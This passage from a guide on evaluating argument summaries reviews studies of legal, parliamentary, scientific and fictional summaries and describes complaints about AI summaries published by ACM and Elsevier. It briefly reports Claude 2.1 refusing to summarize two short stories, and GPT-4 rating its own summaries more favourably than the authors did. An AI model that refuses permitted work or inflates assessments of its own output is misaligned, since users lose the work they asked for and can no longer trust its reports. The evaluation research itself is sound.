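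*Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2024), a study of US Supreme Court opinions, comes closer to testing a central claim. In July 2023, the researchers recruited 120 people, half of them with college degrees. Each person read summaries of five cases, one each on abortion, affirmative action, labor, LGBT rights and police searches. For each case, they were randomly assigned either a GPT-4 summary at a seventh-grade reading level or a summary by legal professionals from the website Justia. They then had to identify the area of law and the direction of the decision, such as whether the judges favored or opposed abortion rights.

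Readers identified the area of law correctly in 96 percent of answers. They got the direction right about 80 percent of the time with the GPT-4 summaries and about 69 percent of the time with the Justia summaries, an estimated difference of 10.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 4 to 18 points).

On a question with two options, people who guess at random will be right about half the time. If every reader either knew the answer or guessed, a score of 80 percent would mean that about 60 percent knew it. For the Justia summaries, the share who knew would be a little under 40 percent. So many people may not have known which way the court had ruled, even after reading a simple summary of a famous case.

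Some readers probably knew the answer beforehand, since the 15 cases included *Dobbs v. Jackson*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion, and *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established a right to same-sex marriage. Prior knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups, because readers were assigned at random, but it could have raised both scores. The study had no group that answered without a summary. If such a group had scored 65 percent, readers would have learned almost nothing about the direction of the rulings from the Justia summaries.

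The two sets of summaries also differed in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 summarizes better than lawyers. According to a standard readability formula, the Justia summaries suited university graduates, while the GPT-4 summaries suited readers aged 13 to 15. Lawyers asked to write for that age group might have done as well. A legal professional had also read and approved all the GPT-4 summaries, so the result may not apply to unchecked ones.

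The direction of a decision is also only part of its central claim. In *Schuette v. Coalition to Defend Affirmative Action*, the court ruled that Michigan's voters could ban the use of race in college admissions. Neither "favor" nor "oppose" describes that ruling accurately. In *Carpenter v. United States*, the court required a warrant for detailed cell phone location records but stressed that its decision was narrow. A reader who missed that limit would still have scored full marks.

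### Writing questions that readers cannot guess

A better test would ask about conditions as well as direction, and would measure what people can answer without the summary. For the parking essay, a multiple-choice question could be "What does the author think the city should do about parking minimums?", with these options:

- Abolish them now
- Keep them until buses run every ten minutes
- Keep them until rents fall
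- Keep them permanently
- The text does not say

Each wrong answer points to a different problem. Readers of Summary A will probably choose immediate abolition, and readers of Summary C permanent minimums. One option includes a false condition about rents because people who are good at tests might otherwise pick the correct answer just because it is the only one with a qualifier. "The text does not say" separates readers who notice a gap from those who have formed a false belief.

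The following rules apply to most arguments:

1. Take the correct answer from the reference claim, and ask about both the author's position and its conditions.
2. Keep the answer out of the question and out of the other questions on the list.
3. Base the wrong options on likely errors, and make them about as long and detailed as the right one.
4. Give the questions to some people who have seen no summary. If they beat chance, rewrite the question or subtract their score from the readers' score.
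5. Give the questions to some people who have read the full text. If they disagree about the answer, the fault lies in the question or the reference claim.
6. Use texts on both sides of each issue, so that readers can't score well by always guessing the popular view.
7. Show each reader only one summary of a given text, and nothing else about it.

A person should check the answer options even if a model drafts them. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) compared model-written and human-written reading questions for Portuguese elementary school students. The models' questions were mostly well formed, but some had unclear answers. The human-written wrong options also attracted more students, which matters because a wrong option that nobody would choose makes the right answer easier to guess.

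Chan and colleagues had readers select every correct statement in each question. With four true-or-false statements, a random guess is completely right one time in 16, compared with one in four for an ordinary four-option question. They also made sure that readers were about equally familiar with the topics in the two conditions they compared.

Their study also shows why the last rule matters. Fifty people understood personalized summaries by GPT-5.2 better than expert-written ones, but they had first discussed the research with a chatbot, so some of what they knew may have come from that conversation. They also always read the expert-written summaries first, so practice could have helped them with the later ones.

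Answers to open questions are harder to guess, but someone has to grade them. The grading prompt in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) separates whether a text addresses a claim from whether it reaches the right conclusion about it. Grading readers' answers this way would distinguish someone who didn't mention the author's position from someone who got it backward.

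The same precautions apply when a model answers the questions. Xu and Ashley's evaluator found that some of GPT-4's answers were legally correct but went well beyond the summary, so it was apparently using what it already knew. Researchers can detect this by asking the questions without a summary, and can require the model to quote the words that support each answer. If the model answers a claim question correctly but can't quote any support from the summary, the summary should get no credit.

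## Scoring whether the structure of the argument survives

A claim question can show that a summary kept the author's thesis, but not that it kept the reasons. Someone who learns only that the city should keep parking minimums until the buses improve can't judge whether the author is right. Some recent metrics therefore score the parts of an argument or the links between them. They take more preparation than entailment or question-based metrics, because a person or a model has to mark up the argument first.

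### Coverage of each argument role

Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, introduced Argument Representation Coverage, which measures how much of each important part of an argument a summary contains. It has four steps:

1. Take the source's important argument roles, which are sentences that experts have labeled as, for example, a reason or a conclusion and that belong in a good summary.
2. Have a language model split each one into atomic facts.
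3. Discard any fact that the original sentence does not entail.
4. Have a judge model compare each remaining fact with the summary and label it covered, missing or wrong.

The third step uses an entailment check to remove faulty splits. In one family law case, a father asked the court to cite the mother for contempt because she had denied him access. The language model turned part of this into "The father applied for denial of access", which the check rejected.

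Two averages then produce the score:

- role score = covered facts in the role ÷ all facts in the role
- ARC score = sum of the role scores ÷ number of roles

Missing and wrong facts both count as zero, but the evaluator can report them separately.

The next table applies these formulas to the parking essay, treating each of its six sentences as one role. The thesis contains two facts, one about keeping the minimums for now and one about when the author's objection ends. A careful reader assigned the labels.

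| Role | Facts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council's plan and definition of the minimums | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Concessions about rents and costs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thesis | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Why people give up their cars | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus frequency and share who drive | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cars on the side streets | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **ARC score** | | **0.42** | **0.42** | **0.42** |

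All three summaries score 2.5/6, although Summary A loses the thesis and Summary B keeps all of it. The thesis has the same weight as the definition of parking minimums, and that weight shrinks as the number of roles grows. In a court opinion with 20 important sentences, leaving out a one-sentence ruling would lower a summary's score by only 0.05.

As with claim questions, an evaluator should report the thesis score separately. ARC already calculates this score, and here it ranks the summaries correctly.

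### How well ARC matches legal experts

Elaraby and Litman used two collections. One has 1,049 Canadian court opinions, averaging 4,382 words, with expert-written summaries averaging 273. The issues, reasons and conclusions that annotators labeled make up about 8 percent of the opinions but two thirds of the summaries, so a summarizer has to find a few important sentences in a long text. The other collection has 40 computer graphics papers, in which 74 percent of the text consists of the authors' own claims, background claims or data. For the papers, Elaraby and Litman scored only the sentences that annotators had given the highest rating for relevance to a summary.

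To test the metric, they used 90 summaries of legal opinions that two legal experts had rated from one to four for coverage of the important arguments. The experts agreed only moderately (weighted kappa 0.46). Removing three summaries on which the experts' ratings differed by more than one point raised the kappa to 0.605. The table shows how closely each metric's ranking of the other 87 matched the ranking by the experts' average rating, using Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

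| Metric | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| ARC with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as judge | 0.509 |
| ARC with GPT-4o as judge | 0.465 |
| FActScore | 0.405 |
| ROUGE-1, which counts shared words | 0.391 |
| Best SummaC variant | 0.387 |
| ARC with Qwen-2.5-7B as judge | 0.329 |

The comparison is fair to the entailment metrics in one respect, because Elaraby and Litman ran them in the reversed direction. But with only 87 summaries, ARC's lead of 0.06 to 0.08 could be chance. Against the second expert's ratings alone, the best SummaC variant scored 0.427 and ARC with GPT-4o 0.401. The choice of judge also mattered at least as much as the choice of metric, since ARC had both the highest and the lowest scores in the table. A better reason to use ARC is that it shows which parts of an argument a summary lost.

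### What ARC found in model summaries

Elaraby and Litman tested eight small, now old, open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On 100 of the court opinions, with GPT-4o as judge, the expert-written summaries scored 0.986 and the best model scored 0.677. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the important arguments in the legal collection appear to come from the expert summaries, which could therefore hardly score much below 1. The comparison is fairer for the papers, where annotators rated the sentences of the source. The human summaries scored 0.838 and the best model 0.799. With DeepSeek as judge, the scores were closer, at 0.813 and 0.806.

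Across all the court opinions, the models omitted 28 to 47 percent of the important facts but misstated only 3 to 6 percent.

In the papers, the best model omitted a third of the important facts and still had an ARC score of about 0.80. ARC gives every role the same weight, so a model can score this high by fully covering roles with few facts and only partly covering roles with many. The score therefore isn't the share of important facts that a summary contains.

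The formula gives only a small penalty for losing the conclusion, but the models usually kept it. In the court opinions, they covered conclusions better than issues or reasons. This was still true when Elaraby and Litman compared roles of similar length, and when they looked only at opinions with most of their arguments near the beginning or the end. In the papers, the models covered claims about earlier research worst.

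Position also affected coverage. Elaraby and Litman matched words to trace summary sentences back to the source and found that the models drew mostly on the beginning and end. In the court opinions, ARC scores tended to be lower when the important arguments came later on average. The correlations ranged from −0.09 to −0.37, and some were not statistically significant. Such a correlation can detect a decline toward the end of a text but not a dip in the middle, so it doesn't directly confirm the word-matching result. In the papers, position and ARC score had no consistent relationship.

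Prompting models to focus on key arguments did not reliably improve their scores. Qwen-2.5-7B's score rose from 0.676 to 0.703 on the court opinions but fell from 0.799 to 0.754 on the papers. The prompt lowered scores on the papers for all four models that Elaraby and Litman tried it with.

ARC also doesn't penalize padding, so a summary that copied the whole source would score 1. In a separate check on 100 court opinions, Qwen-2.5-7B covered almost as many important facts as the 14-billion-parameter version (about 64 percent each). But its precision, which measures how much of a summary is important, was 0.63 versus 0.88 for the larger model. An evaluator should compare summaries of similar length or also report precision.

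*Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (Elaraby, Elhady and Litman, 2026) reports scores for newer models on the same 1,049 opinions. GPT-5-mini reached 0.742 and Qwen3-14B reached 0.738, hardly better than the best older model's 0.725, although the two studies may have used different judges. Neither is among the strongest models available now, so these scores don't show how well the strongest ones would do.

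The same study tested whether training small models on other summaries would improve them. Training on 1,000 summaries by Qwen3-14B raised the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.658 to 0.781, and ten examples gave most of the benefit. Training on expert-written summaries lowered the score to 0.526. Some models trained this way wrote fluent summaries of the procedural background or one party's allegations but left out the court's decision. One well-formed summary of 265 words scored zero. Elaraby and colleagues acknowledge that some facts deserve more weight than others, and suggest learning the weights from experts.

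### Turning a debate into a graph

ARC checks whether each statement appears in the summary, but not which side it supports. Cunningham and colleagues examine this for debates in the European Parliament. They build one graph from the transcript and another from the summary. Each graph contains the provisions under debate and the speakers' arguments, and its links show whether an argument supports or attacks a provision or another argument.

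A formula called DF-QuAD then gives every provision a strength between 0 and 1. A provision starts at 0.5, which means that support and opposition are equal, and each argument starts at 0.2. If all the arguments bear directly on the provision, the calculation is:

- combined support = 1 − 0.8^(number of supporters)
- combined attack = 1 − 0.8^(number of attackers)
- strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (combined support − combined attack)

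The 0.8 is 1 minus the argument's starting strength. Each additional argument on the same side adds less than the one before it.

Suppose three arguments support a provision and four attack it, and a summary keeps all three supporters but only one attacker.

| | Transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Combined support | 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 | 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 |
| Combined attack | 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.590 | 1 − 0.8¹ = 0.200 |
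| Strength | 0.449 | 0.644 |

Net opposition has become net support, even though speakers really made all four of the arguments in the summary.

When one argument supports or attacks another, the formula first adjusts the target's strength. A single supporter raises that strength from 0.2 to 0.36, but a single attacker lowers it only to 0.16, so rebuttals have little effect. If one speaker supports a provision and another rebuts that speaker, the provision's strength is 0.58. Omitting the rebuttal from a summary raises it only to 0.60, however convincing the rebuttal was.

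### What the graphs showed

Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, two of Anthropic's models, summarize two debates from 2006 to 2008. The table lists three conventional scores, then two from the graphs.

| Measure | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word pairs (ROUGE-2) | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
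| Sentence entailment | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Provisions with the same balance | 26% | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| Provisions within 0.1 of their original strength | 52% | 30% | 40% | 0% |

A provision keeps the same balance if its strength is on the same side of 0.5 in both graphs. By this measure, the summaries preserved the balance for only 19 to 53 percent of provisions. BERTScore hardly differed between the summaries, and in the first debate Haiku scored higher on entailment despite doing worse on both graph measures. ROUGE-2 did separate the two models in the same order as the graph measures, but it increases with copied wording, so the difference may reflect how closely each model followed the speakers' phrasing.

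The paper lists the strengths of seven provisions from the second debate:

| Provision | Transcript | Sonnet summary | Haiku summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 13 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Every provision appears stronger in both summaries than in the transcript. Provision 15 called on the European Commission and member states to continue the Better Regulation program. Its strength rose from 0.47 in the transcript, which indicates slight net opposition, to 0.89 in Haiku's summary. The graph of Haiku's summary has three arguments for the provision and only one against it, a member's criticism that the report could worsen social inequality by supporting large companies. Sonnet's graph has five arguments for it and six against.

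### Testing the graph scores

Cunningham and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and two debates are too few to estimate how often summaries distort a debate. The graphs also depend on Claude Haiku 4.5, which classified each pair of statements as linked by support, linked by attack or not linked. Its labels matched those of experts in EU politics on 68 percent of 481 pairs. The experts themselves agreed on only 76.6 percent, so some of the difficulty lies in the task. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) reports that a language model was much worse at recovering the links between arguments when it also had to find the arguments.

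Some of the links for provision 15 are doubtful. One of the three supporting statements in Haiku's summary is that isolation is not an option and the EU must ensure growth and jobs. One of the attacks in Sonnet's summary is that state aid amounts to taxation. Neither statement is about the Better Regulation program.

The direct arguments alone don't account for the published strengths either. Three supporters and one attacker give a strength of 0.644, but the published figure is 0.89, so the difference must come from links between arguments. For Sonnet's summary, five supporters and six attackers give 0.467, almost exactly the transcript's strength. The published figure is 0.54, which is above 0.5, so the summary counts as reversing the balance on the provision.

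One likely cause is that the two graphs follow different rules. In the transcript, an argument can support or attack only earlier arguments. In the summary, links can run both ways, so two sentences can support each other. This may be common, because the classifier's instructions count agreement as support, and agreement usually goes both ways. Under the formula, two such sentences raise each other's strength until both are close to 1. If they also support a provision that nothing attacks, its strength reaches about 1.00, compared with 0.74 if the link between them ran only one way. The paper doesn't report how many such loops the summaries contain, so some of the rise in strength may come from the method. Using the same rule for both graphs would show whether it does.

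The balance measure also penalizes tiny departures from 0.5. A provision that moves from 0.499 to 0.501 fails, while provision 10 passes in Haiku's summary despite moving from 0.53 to 1.00. Four of the seven provisions in the table have transcript strengths that round to 0.50, so small differences could decide their results. An evaluator could treat strengths from 0.45 to 0.55 as "contested" and check whether each provision stays supported, contested or opposed. By that test, Sonnet's summary preserves four of the seven provisions and Haiku's preserves one.

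The formula also works badly with large numbers of arguments. If 40 arguments support a provision and 20 attack it, both combined values are close to 1 and the strength is 0.506. A summary with four supporters and two attackers has the same proportions but a strength of 0.615, so it would fail the test of staying within 0.1 of the original. This is a realistic problem because the debates in the dataset contain 107 to 198 arguments each. A provision that nobody mentions also has a strength of 0.5, the same as one that is evenly debated.

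Changing the arguments' starting strength to 0.15 or 0.25 made little difference to the results and would not fix any of these problems. The share of a provision's relevant arguments that favor it is a simpler measure that avoids the last problem. In the first debate, the average share was 53 percent in the transcript, 52 percent in Sonnet's summary and 58 percent in Haiku's. In the second, it was 50, 52 and 65 percent. Sonnet's summaries look well balanced on this measure, though an average can hide errors in opposite directions. Haiku's summary of the second debate leaned toward the provisions on every measure that could show it, so it probably did omit opposing arguments. The figure of 19 to 53 percent is much less certain. Anyone who uses this method should publish the number of arguments on each side alongside the strengths, and have a person check the links for the most important provisions.

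*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), an earlier study of the same parliament, scored speakers instead of provisions. It extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker and compared it with the speech. Across five models, summaries tended to leave out people who spoke in the middle of a debate. Left-of-center parties fared better than others, mainly because summaries omitted their speakers less often, not because they described them more accurately. Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers did not reduce these differences. Summarizing each speech first, under headings such as "position" and "argument", and then combining the results reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models, but the differences between parties remained.

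### Summaries of many short arguments

A public consultation may produce thousands of short comments with no single author or thesis. Key point analysis condenses them into a list of short statements and counts how many comments make each point. Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025), in *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, score such a list against a reference list:

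- coverage = reference key points that the list covers ÷ all reference key points
- redundancy = 1 − (distinct statements in the list ÷ all statements in the list)

The second score, redundancy, is necessary because a system can raise its coverage by producing a long, repetitive list. Altemeyer and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to do the counting and averaged ten runs. They compared the results with four annotators' judgments of 126 generated statements on three topics. Coverage had a correlation of 0.767 with the annotators' scores across all topics and 0.803 within topics. For redundancy, the correlations were 0.852 and 0.824. These are the best results from nine temperature settings, but the worst setting still gave 0.725 for coverage across topics. Agreement is unlikely to be this close for essays, where the judge has to recognize a thesis in a longer text.

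A reliable score also requires a good reference list. In Shi and Cocarascu's *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery* (2026), annotators checked the lists for the same three topics and judged that nearly half of the key points repeated others. One annotator reduced five key points in favor of mandatory child vaccination to two, that it saves lives and that children should not suffer from preventable diseases. A summary with only those two statements would contain every distinct idea, but a strict judge would give it a coverage score of 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. Evaluators should remove duplicates from the reference list before scoring.

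Coverage gives every key point the same weight, however many people made it. In one topic that Shi and Cocarascu examined, the most common key point had 38 arguments behind it and several others had fewer than ten. Equal weighting rewards summaries that keep minority views, which systems might otherwise neglect. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that every model it tested represented minority views less well than other views when summarizing 1,000 opinions. But readers also need to know which views are common, so a summary should give the number of comments behind each point, and an evaluator should check those numbers separately.

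A list can also cover a point while misrepresenting how the source treats it. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) addresses this in chatbots' answers to contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. A judge model labels each key point as asserted, dismissed or absent, where "dismissed" means the answer mentions the point only to counter it. The judge agreed with each of two human annotators (kappa 0.90 and 0.89) slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.85).

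An evaluator could apply the same labels to a source and its summary and look for differences. A summary that asserts a point the source dismisses is in error, even though a simple coverage score would count the point as covered. Concessions need a fourth label, such as "granted but outweighed". With it, the evaluator could identify the error in parking Summary A, which repeats the concession about rents but omits what outweighs it.

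## Asking the author

Every method described so far depends on someone deciding what the text argues. The reversed entailment test needs a reference claim, a claim question needs a correct answer, and ARC needs labeled roles. Authors can help by writing the reference claim or by judging the finished summaries. These two jobs need different safeguards, because even the person who knows best what a text was meant to argue may judge a summary poorly.

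### Who should write the reference claim

An author can write the claim for the test, but evaluators often save effort by using something the author has already published, such as a title. Syed and colleagues did this in Webis-ConcluGen-21, a collection of 136,996 argumentative texts, each paired with a conclusion. In 61,695 of the pairs, the text is a ChangeMyView post and the conclusion is its title.

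The other 75,301 pairs come mostly from debate websites, and their conclusions are a weaker guide to what the author meant. On Kialo, the largest of these sources, moderators arrange arguments in a tree, and the collection pairs each supporting argument with the claim above it, which someone else may have written. About 82 percent of the words in the debate conclusions don't appear in the argument, compared with 33 percent for the ChangeMyView titles. An evaluator who wants authors' own claims should use only the ChangeMyView pairs.

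Even an author's own title can be a bad reference claim. Some ChangeMyView titles don't follow from the post, so no summarizer could recover them from the text alone. The titles average 15 words, which leaves little room for conditions. Suppose the parking essay had the headline "Keep parking minimums" and an evaluator used it as the reference claim. Summary C would pass because it entails the headline. Summary B is the only summary that kept the whole claim, but it would fail because it accepts abolition once the buses improve.

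Abstracts carry the same risk, since researchers write them partly to attract readers. Some of the medical abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee used already had generalized conclusions. An evaluator who takes the reference claim from an abstract should compare it with the results section and restore any missing population, dose or time limit. Removing the abstract from the text that the models summarize also helps, because otherwise a model can pass by copying it.

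Some authors also publish a one-sentence summary. Cachola, Lo and colleagues (2020) collected these summaries for *TLDR* from OpenReview, a website where computer scientists submit papers for peer review. They also trained students to condense the reviewers' descriptions of the same papers. Two researchers then recorded what each kind of summary contained for 76 papers.

| Content | Authors' summaries | Summaries based on reviews |
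|---|---|---|
| Type of contribution, such as a method or dataset | 68.4% | 76.3% |
| Details of the work | 43.4% | 57.9% |
| Results or findings | 29.0% | 17.1% |
| Value of the work, such as "novel" or "state-of-the-art" | 23.7% | 7.9% |

The authors promoted their work three times as often as the reviewers did. Fewer than a third of the authors' sentences gave a result, which is a bigger problem for an evaluator. "We propose a method for training networks" can't serve as a reference claim because it describes a contribution without giving a result.

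A short summary can also make a claim stronger than it is in the paper. In one example, the paper's conclusion describes a result as "suggesting" that a new measure captures important information about a neural network, but the one-sentence summary uses "demonstrate". An evaluator would have to check whether another part of the paper justifies the stronger word.

Summaries by other researchers avoid the author's self-promotion but bring in the other researchers' interests. *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) presents BiomedTLDR, a collection of 35,626 short summaries of 29,356 papers, mostly in biology and medicine. It calls the summaries "researcher-authored", meaning that they were written by researchers who cited the papers in review articles, not by the papers' own authors. The review writers added a sentence or two about some of the entries in their bibliographies.

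One of these notes concerns a 1999 paper on dairy cattle. The abstract reports new evidence for the location of a stretch of DNA that affects milk production. The note says the paper "shows how" researchers can apply a mapping method to farm animals. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the note makes the method the main point, probably because the method was most relevant to the review. Lyu and Ke acknowledge that such notes can reflect personal perspectives or criticisms.

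Researchers who summarize the same paper also choose different words. On ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, different people's notes on the same paper scored 0.273 against each other. Summaries by Gemma 3, the highest-scoring of five models, scored 0.263 against the human notes. A low score against any single note is therefore weak evidence that a summary is wrong.

Trained annotators have the advantage of working from the same text as the summarizer, so they can't rely on what the author privately meant. They do worst when the thesis is implicit, as it often is in editorials. Annotators of research papers also need to know the field.

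A language model is the cheapest option for drafting a reference claim, but it may repeat the author's overstatements. *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024) examined peer reviews written by language models. In the sections on a paper's strengths, 53.2 percent of the statements simply rephrased the submission, and most of the others drew on its abstract and introduction. Human reviewers questioned 34.5 percent of these strengths for accepted papers and 51.9 percent for rejected ones.

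Older models often failed to find the claim. Syed and colleagues had two professional writers judge conclusions that the team's models generated. For ChangeMyView posts, both writers accepted only 36 percent of the best model's conclusions as valid. Most of the rejected ones were about the wrong thing or took the wrong side. Current models are much more capable, but these are still the first two errors to look for in a model's draft. Using the same model to write both the reference claim and the summary is also unwise, because if it misreads the text the same way twice, the summary will pass.

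For most texts, it is best to have the author write the central claim for the test and a second reader confirm it from the text. If the author is dead or doesn't reply, two annotators can write the claim independently and settle their differences by rereading the source. For a collection too large for people to read, it is reasonable to have a model draft the claims, as long as someone checks a sample against the full texts.

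### Authors as judges of summaries

The most detailed test of authors as judges used fiction. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited nine experienced writers, who supplied 25 short stories never published online, so the models could not have seen the stories, or anyone's analysis of them, in training. The researchers asked GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B for summaries of about 400 words. Summaries from GPT-4 and Llama averaged about 500 words, and those from Claude averaged 373. Claude refused to summarize two stories. The writers rated the summaries of their own stories from one to four on several qualities.

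| | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating for faithfulness | 3.12 | 2.65 | 1.92 |
| Full marks for faithfulness | 44% | 30% | 8% |
| Full marks for coverage | 56% | 39% | 12% |
| Full marks for analysis of themes | 56% | 43% | 20% |

Llama could not read the longer stories in one piece and had to combine summaries of their parts, which partly explains its low scores.

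Subbiah and colleagues report that all three models made faithfulness mistakes in more than half of their summaries. That figure counts every summary without full marks, including those the writer rated "mostly accurate but some details aren't clear". But when seven of the writers later marked individual errors, they found an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors in summaries that had received full marks, defined as "everything is correct", and 0.87 in those rated three. An evaluator who wants an error rate should therefore ask authors to mark individual errors, because an overall rating can hide them.

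Some of the errors would be hard for an outsider to catch. One story uses the words "The cold settled into me" to imply that its narrator dies on a mountain, but a summary said that the narrator had decided to stay at the summit. The writers were also faster, taking 5 to 10 minutes to judge the summaries of one story, while the researchers needed 60 to 90 minutes to read a story and review its summaries. The writers received $50 per story.

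GPT-4 and Claude then answered the same rating questions. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the writers' at 0.46 for coverage, 0.37 for faithfulness and 0.21 for analysis. None of Claude's correlations was statistically significant. Claude gave 85 percent of the summaries full marks for faithfulness, while the writers gave full marks to 27 percent. GPT-4 overrated its own summaries, giving 64 percent of them full marks for faithfulness, while the writers gave full marks to 44 percent. Ratings from MiniCheck, a specialized fact-checking model, correlated with the writers' faithfulness ratings at only 0.20.

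These models date from 2023, so their scores don't show how well a current LLM judge would do. Stories also have no thesis to preserve, but they share one problem with opinion writing. All three models did somewhat worse on the ten stories with an unreliable narrator, whose statements the reader is not supposed to believe. A columnist can mislead a model in a similar way by stating an opponent's view without a warning, in order to attack it later.

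An earlier study, *Generative AI as a Tool for Environmental Health Research Translation* (Anderson, Kanneganti and colleagues, 2023), tested ChatGPT's summaries of five research papers by colleagues and collaborators at the University of Louisville. The researchers gave the full text of each paper to the February 4, 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is also long out of date. One author of each paper rated the responses to four prompts on a five-point scale. The researchers told the raters only that the summaries "were written about their work", so the raters did not know that a machine had produced them.

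| Prompt | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Summarize the findings in 500 words | 3.4 |
| Summarize the paper at an eighth-grade reading level | 3.9 |
| What are the real-world impacts? | 3.9 |
| What is the most important finding? | 4.1 |

The authors gave the highest ratings when the model was asked directly for the main finding. This may mean a model is better at identifying a central claim than at giving it due prominence in a long summary. But a short answer also has less room for errors, and five papers are too few to tell.

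The authors found mistakes that matter to a paper's argument. One summary linked measures of well-being to cardiovascular disease, when the study had linked them to the risk of disease. Another described questions about pollution and greenery near people's homes that were not part of the study.

Cachola and colleagues also used authors as judges, but didn't ask them whether a summary captured the point of the paper, which an author is the ideal person to judge. They emailed researchers and asked them to rate machine-written one-sentence summaries of their papers as false or misleading, partly accurate or mostly correct. The 29 researchers who replied covered 64 papers, and summaries from each of the two models averaged 2.5 out of 3. The instructions were to ignore whether a summary was comprehensive, so a true sentence about a minor detail could get full marks.

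Few tests seem to have asked scholars to judge newer models' summaries of their own work. Most of the recent evidence comes from authors who found that a publisher had added AI-written text to their papers.

### Authors' complaints about publishers' summaries

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional society that publishes much of the research in computer science. In mid-December 2025, it began adding AI-generated summaries to paper pages in its Digital Library. The summary appeared first, and readers had to select a tab to see the author's abstract. Casey Fiesler, a researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, drew wide attention to the change on social media.

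Some authors also objected to the content. One, who posts as wilbowma, checked several summaries and reported that all of them contained subtle inaccuracies that could easily mislead even experts. The same author urged others to check the summaries of their own papers and report mistakes to ACM.

In a statement quoted in the post, ACM said that it had consulted a range of the library's users, was tuning its model to make the summaries readable, and regularly audited them for errors. The summaries were part of a new paid service called Premium. Jack Davidson and Wayne Graves explain why ACM introduced it in Communications of the ACM (2026), the society's magazine. ACM was making all its papers free to read but still had to pay for the library's upkeep, and many institutions that use the library heavily publish little with ACM, so they contribute little in publishing fees. Davidson and Graves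 add that users increasingly expect modern tools for finding research. They describe the December release as a "soft launch" that let ACM make adjustments before the official start on January 1, 2026.

Nelson (2026), who serves on the ACM Digital Library's board, writes in *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?* that nobody told the board the summaries would replace abstracts as the default. Nelson calls the change "a terrible idea". ACM soon put the authors' abstracts first again. It now clearly labels the summaries as AI-generated and shows the date when the model produced each one.

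The label and date show where a summary came from, but they don't correct it. Nelson suggested letting authors edit the summaries directly, as on a wiki. That would help with recent papers, but one of ACM's journals goes back to 1954, and many of the library's authors can't be reached. Asking permission before publishing a summary would have the same problem.

One wrong number can do a lot of damage, as a case at the academic publisher Elsevier shows. According to Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025), Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student, had studied radioactive particles left by British atomic tests off Western Australia in the 1950s. Her team made 51 measurements. In March 2025, she found that Elsevier had added AI-generated questions and answers below her abstract, and one answer put the number at three. The model had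 apparently confused her study with earlier research she cited.

Unlike the wrong percentage in parking Summary B, which leaves the author's argument intact, the wrong number here destroys the argument. Williams-Hoffman said that three measurements could not support her conclusions and that she would "toss" any paper in her field that relied on so few. A summary with this error could state her central claim correctly and still lead other scientists to ignore it. This is a good reason to ask authors which facts their claim depends on, as well as what the claim is.

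The correction took several weeks and many messages, and Elsevier later deleted the whole section without telling her. A company spokeswoman said the answers were part of a short test with human oversight, and that Elsevier had labeled them as AI-generated and linked to the sources. A colleague of Williams-Hoffman who found similar mistakes in a summary of his paper never got a reply from the journal.

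These complaints prove that errors reach readers, but they can't show how often. In March 2026, *SciSummary Partners with ACM to Bring AI Summarization to 300,000+ Research Papers* (Heckel, 2026) announced that SciSummary was summarizing more than 300,000 papers for the ACM library. Suppose 100 authors complained about real errors. If only those authors had checked their summaries, the error rate among checked summaries would be 100 percent. If 10,000 authors had checked and everyone who found an error complained, the rate would be 1 percent. Nelson, who calls the evidence "anecdotal", points out that people rarely post about things they feel neutral or mildly positive about.

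To estimate how often summaries contain errors, a publisher would have to choose papers at random, ask their authors to check the summaries, and report how many authors replied and how many found errors. ACM's audits could provide this estimate if ACM published how it selected the papers and what counted as a failure.

### Why an author can be a poor judge

Authors may judge a summary by what they meant instead of what they wrote. *Reading Subtext* encouraged this by giving full marks for analysis only to summaries that captured what the writer had "hoped to communicate". That standard is sensible for fiction, but it can penalize a summarizer when the writer failed to convey a theme. With an argument, the same standard can excuse a bad summary. Suppose the parking essay's author privately wants the minimums to stay forever and mentioned the buses only to sound reasonable. That author might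 approve Summary C, even though it doesn't match what they wrote.

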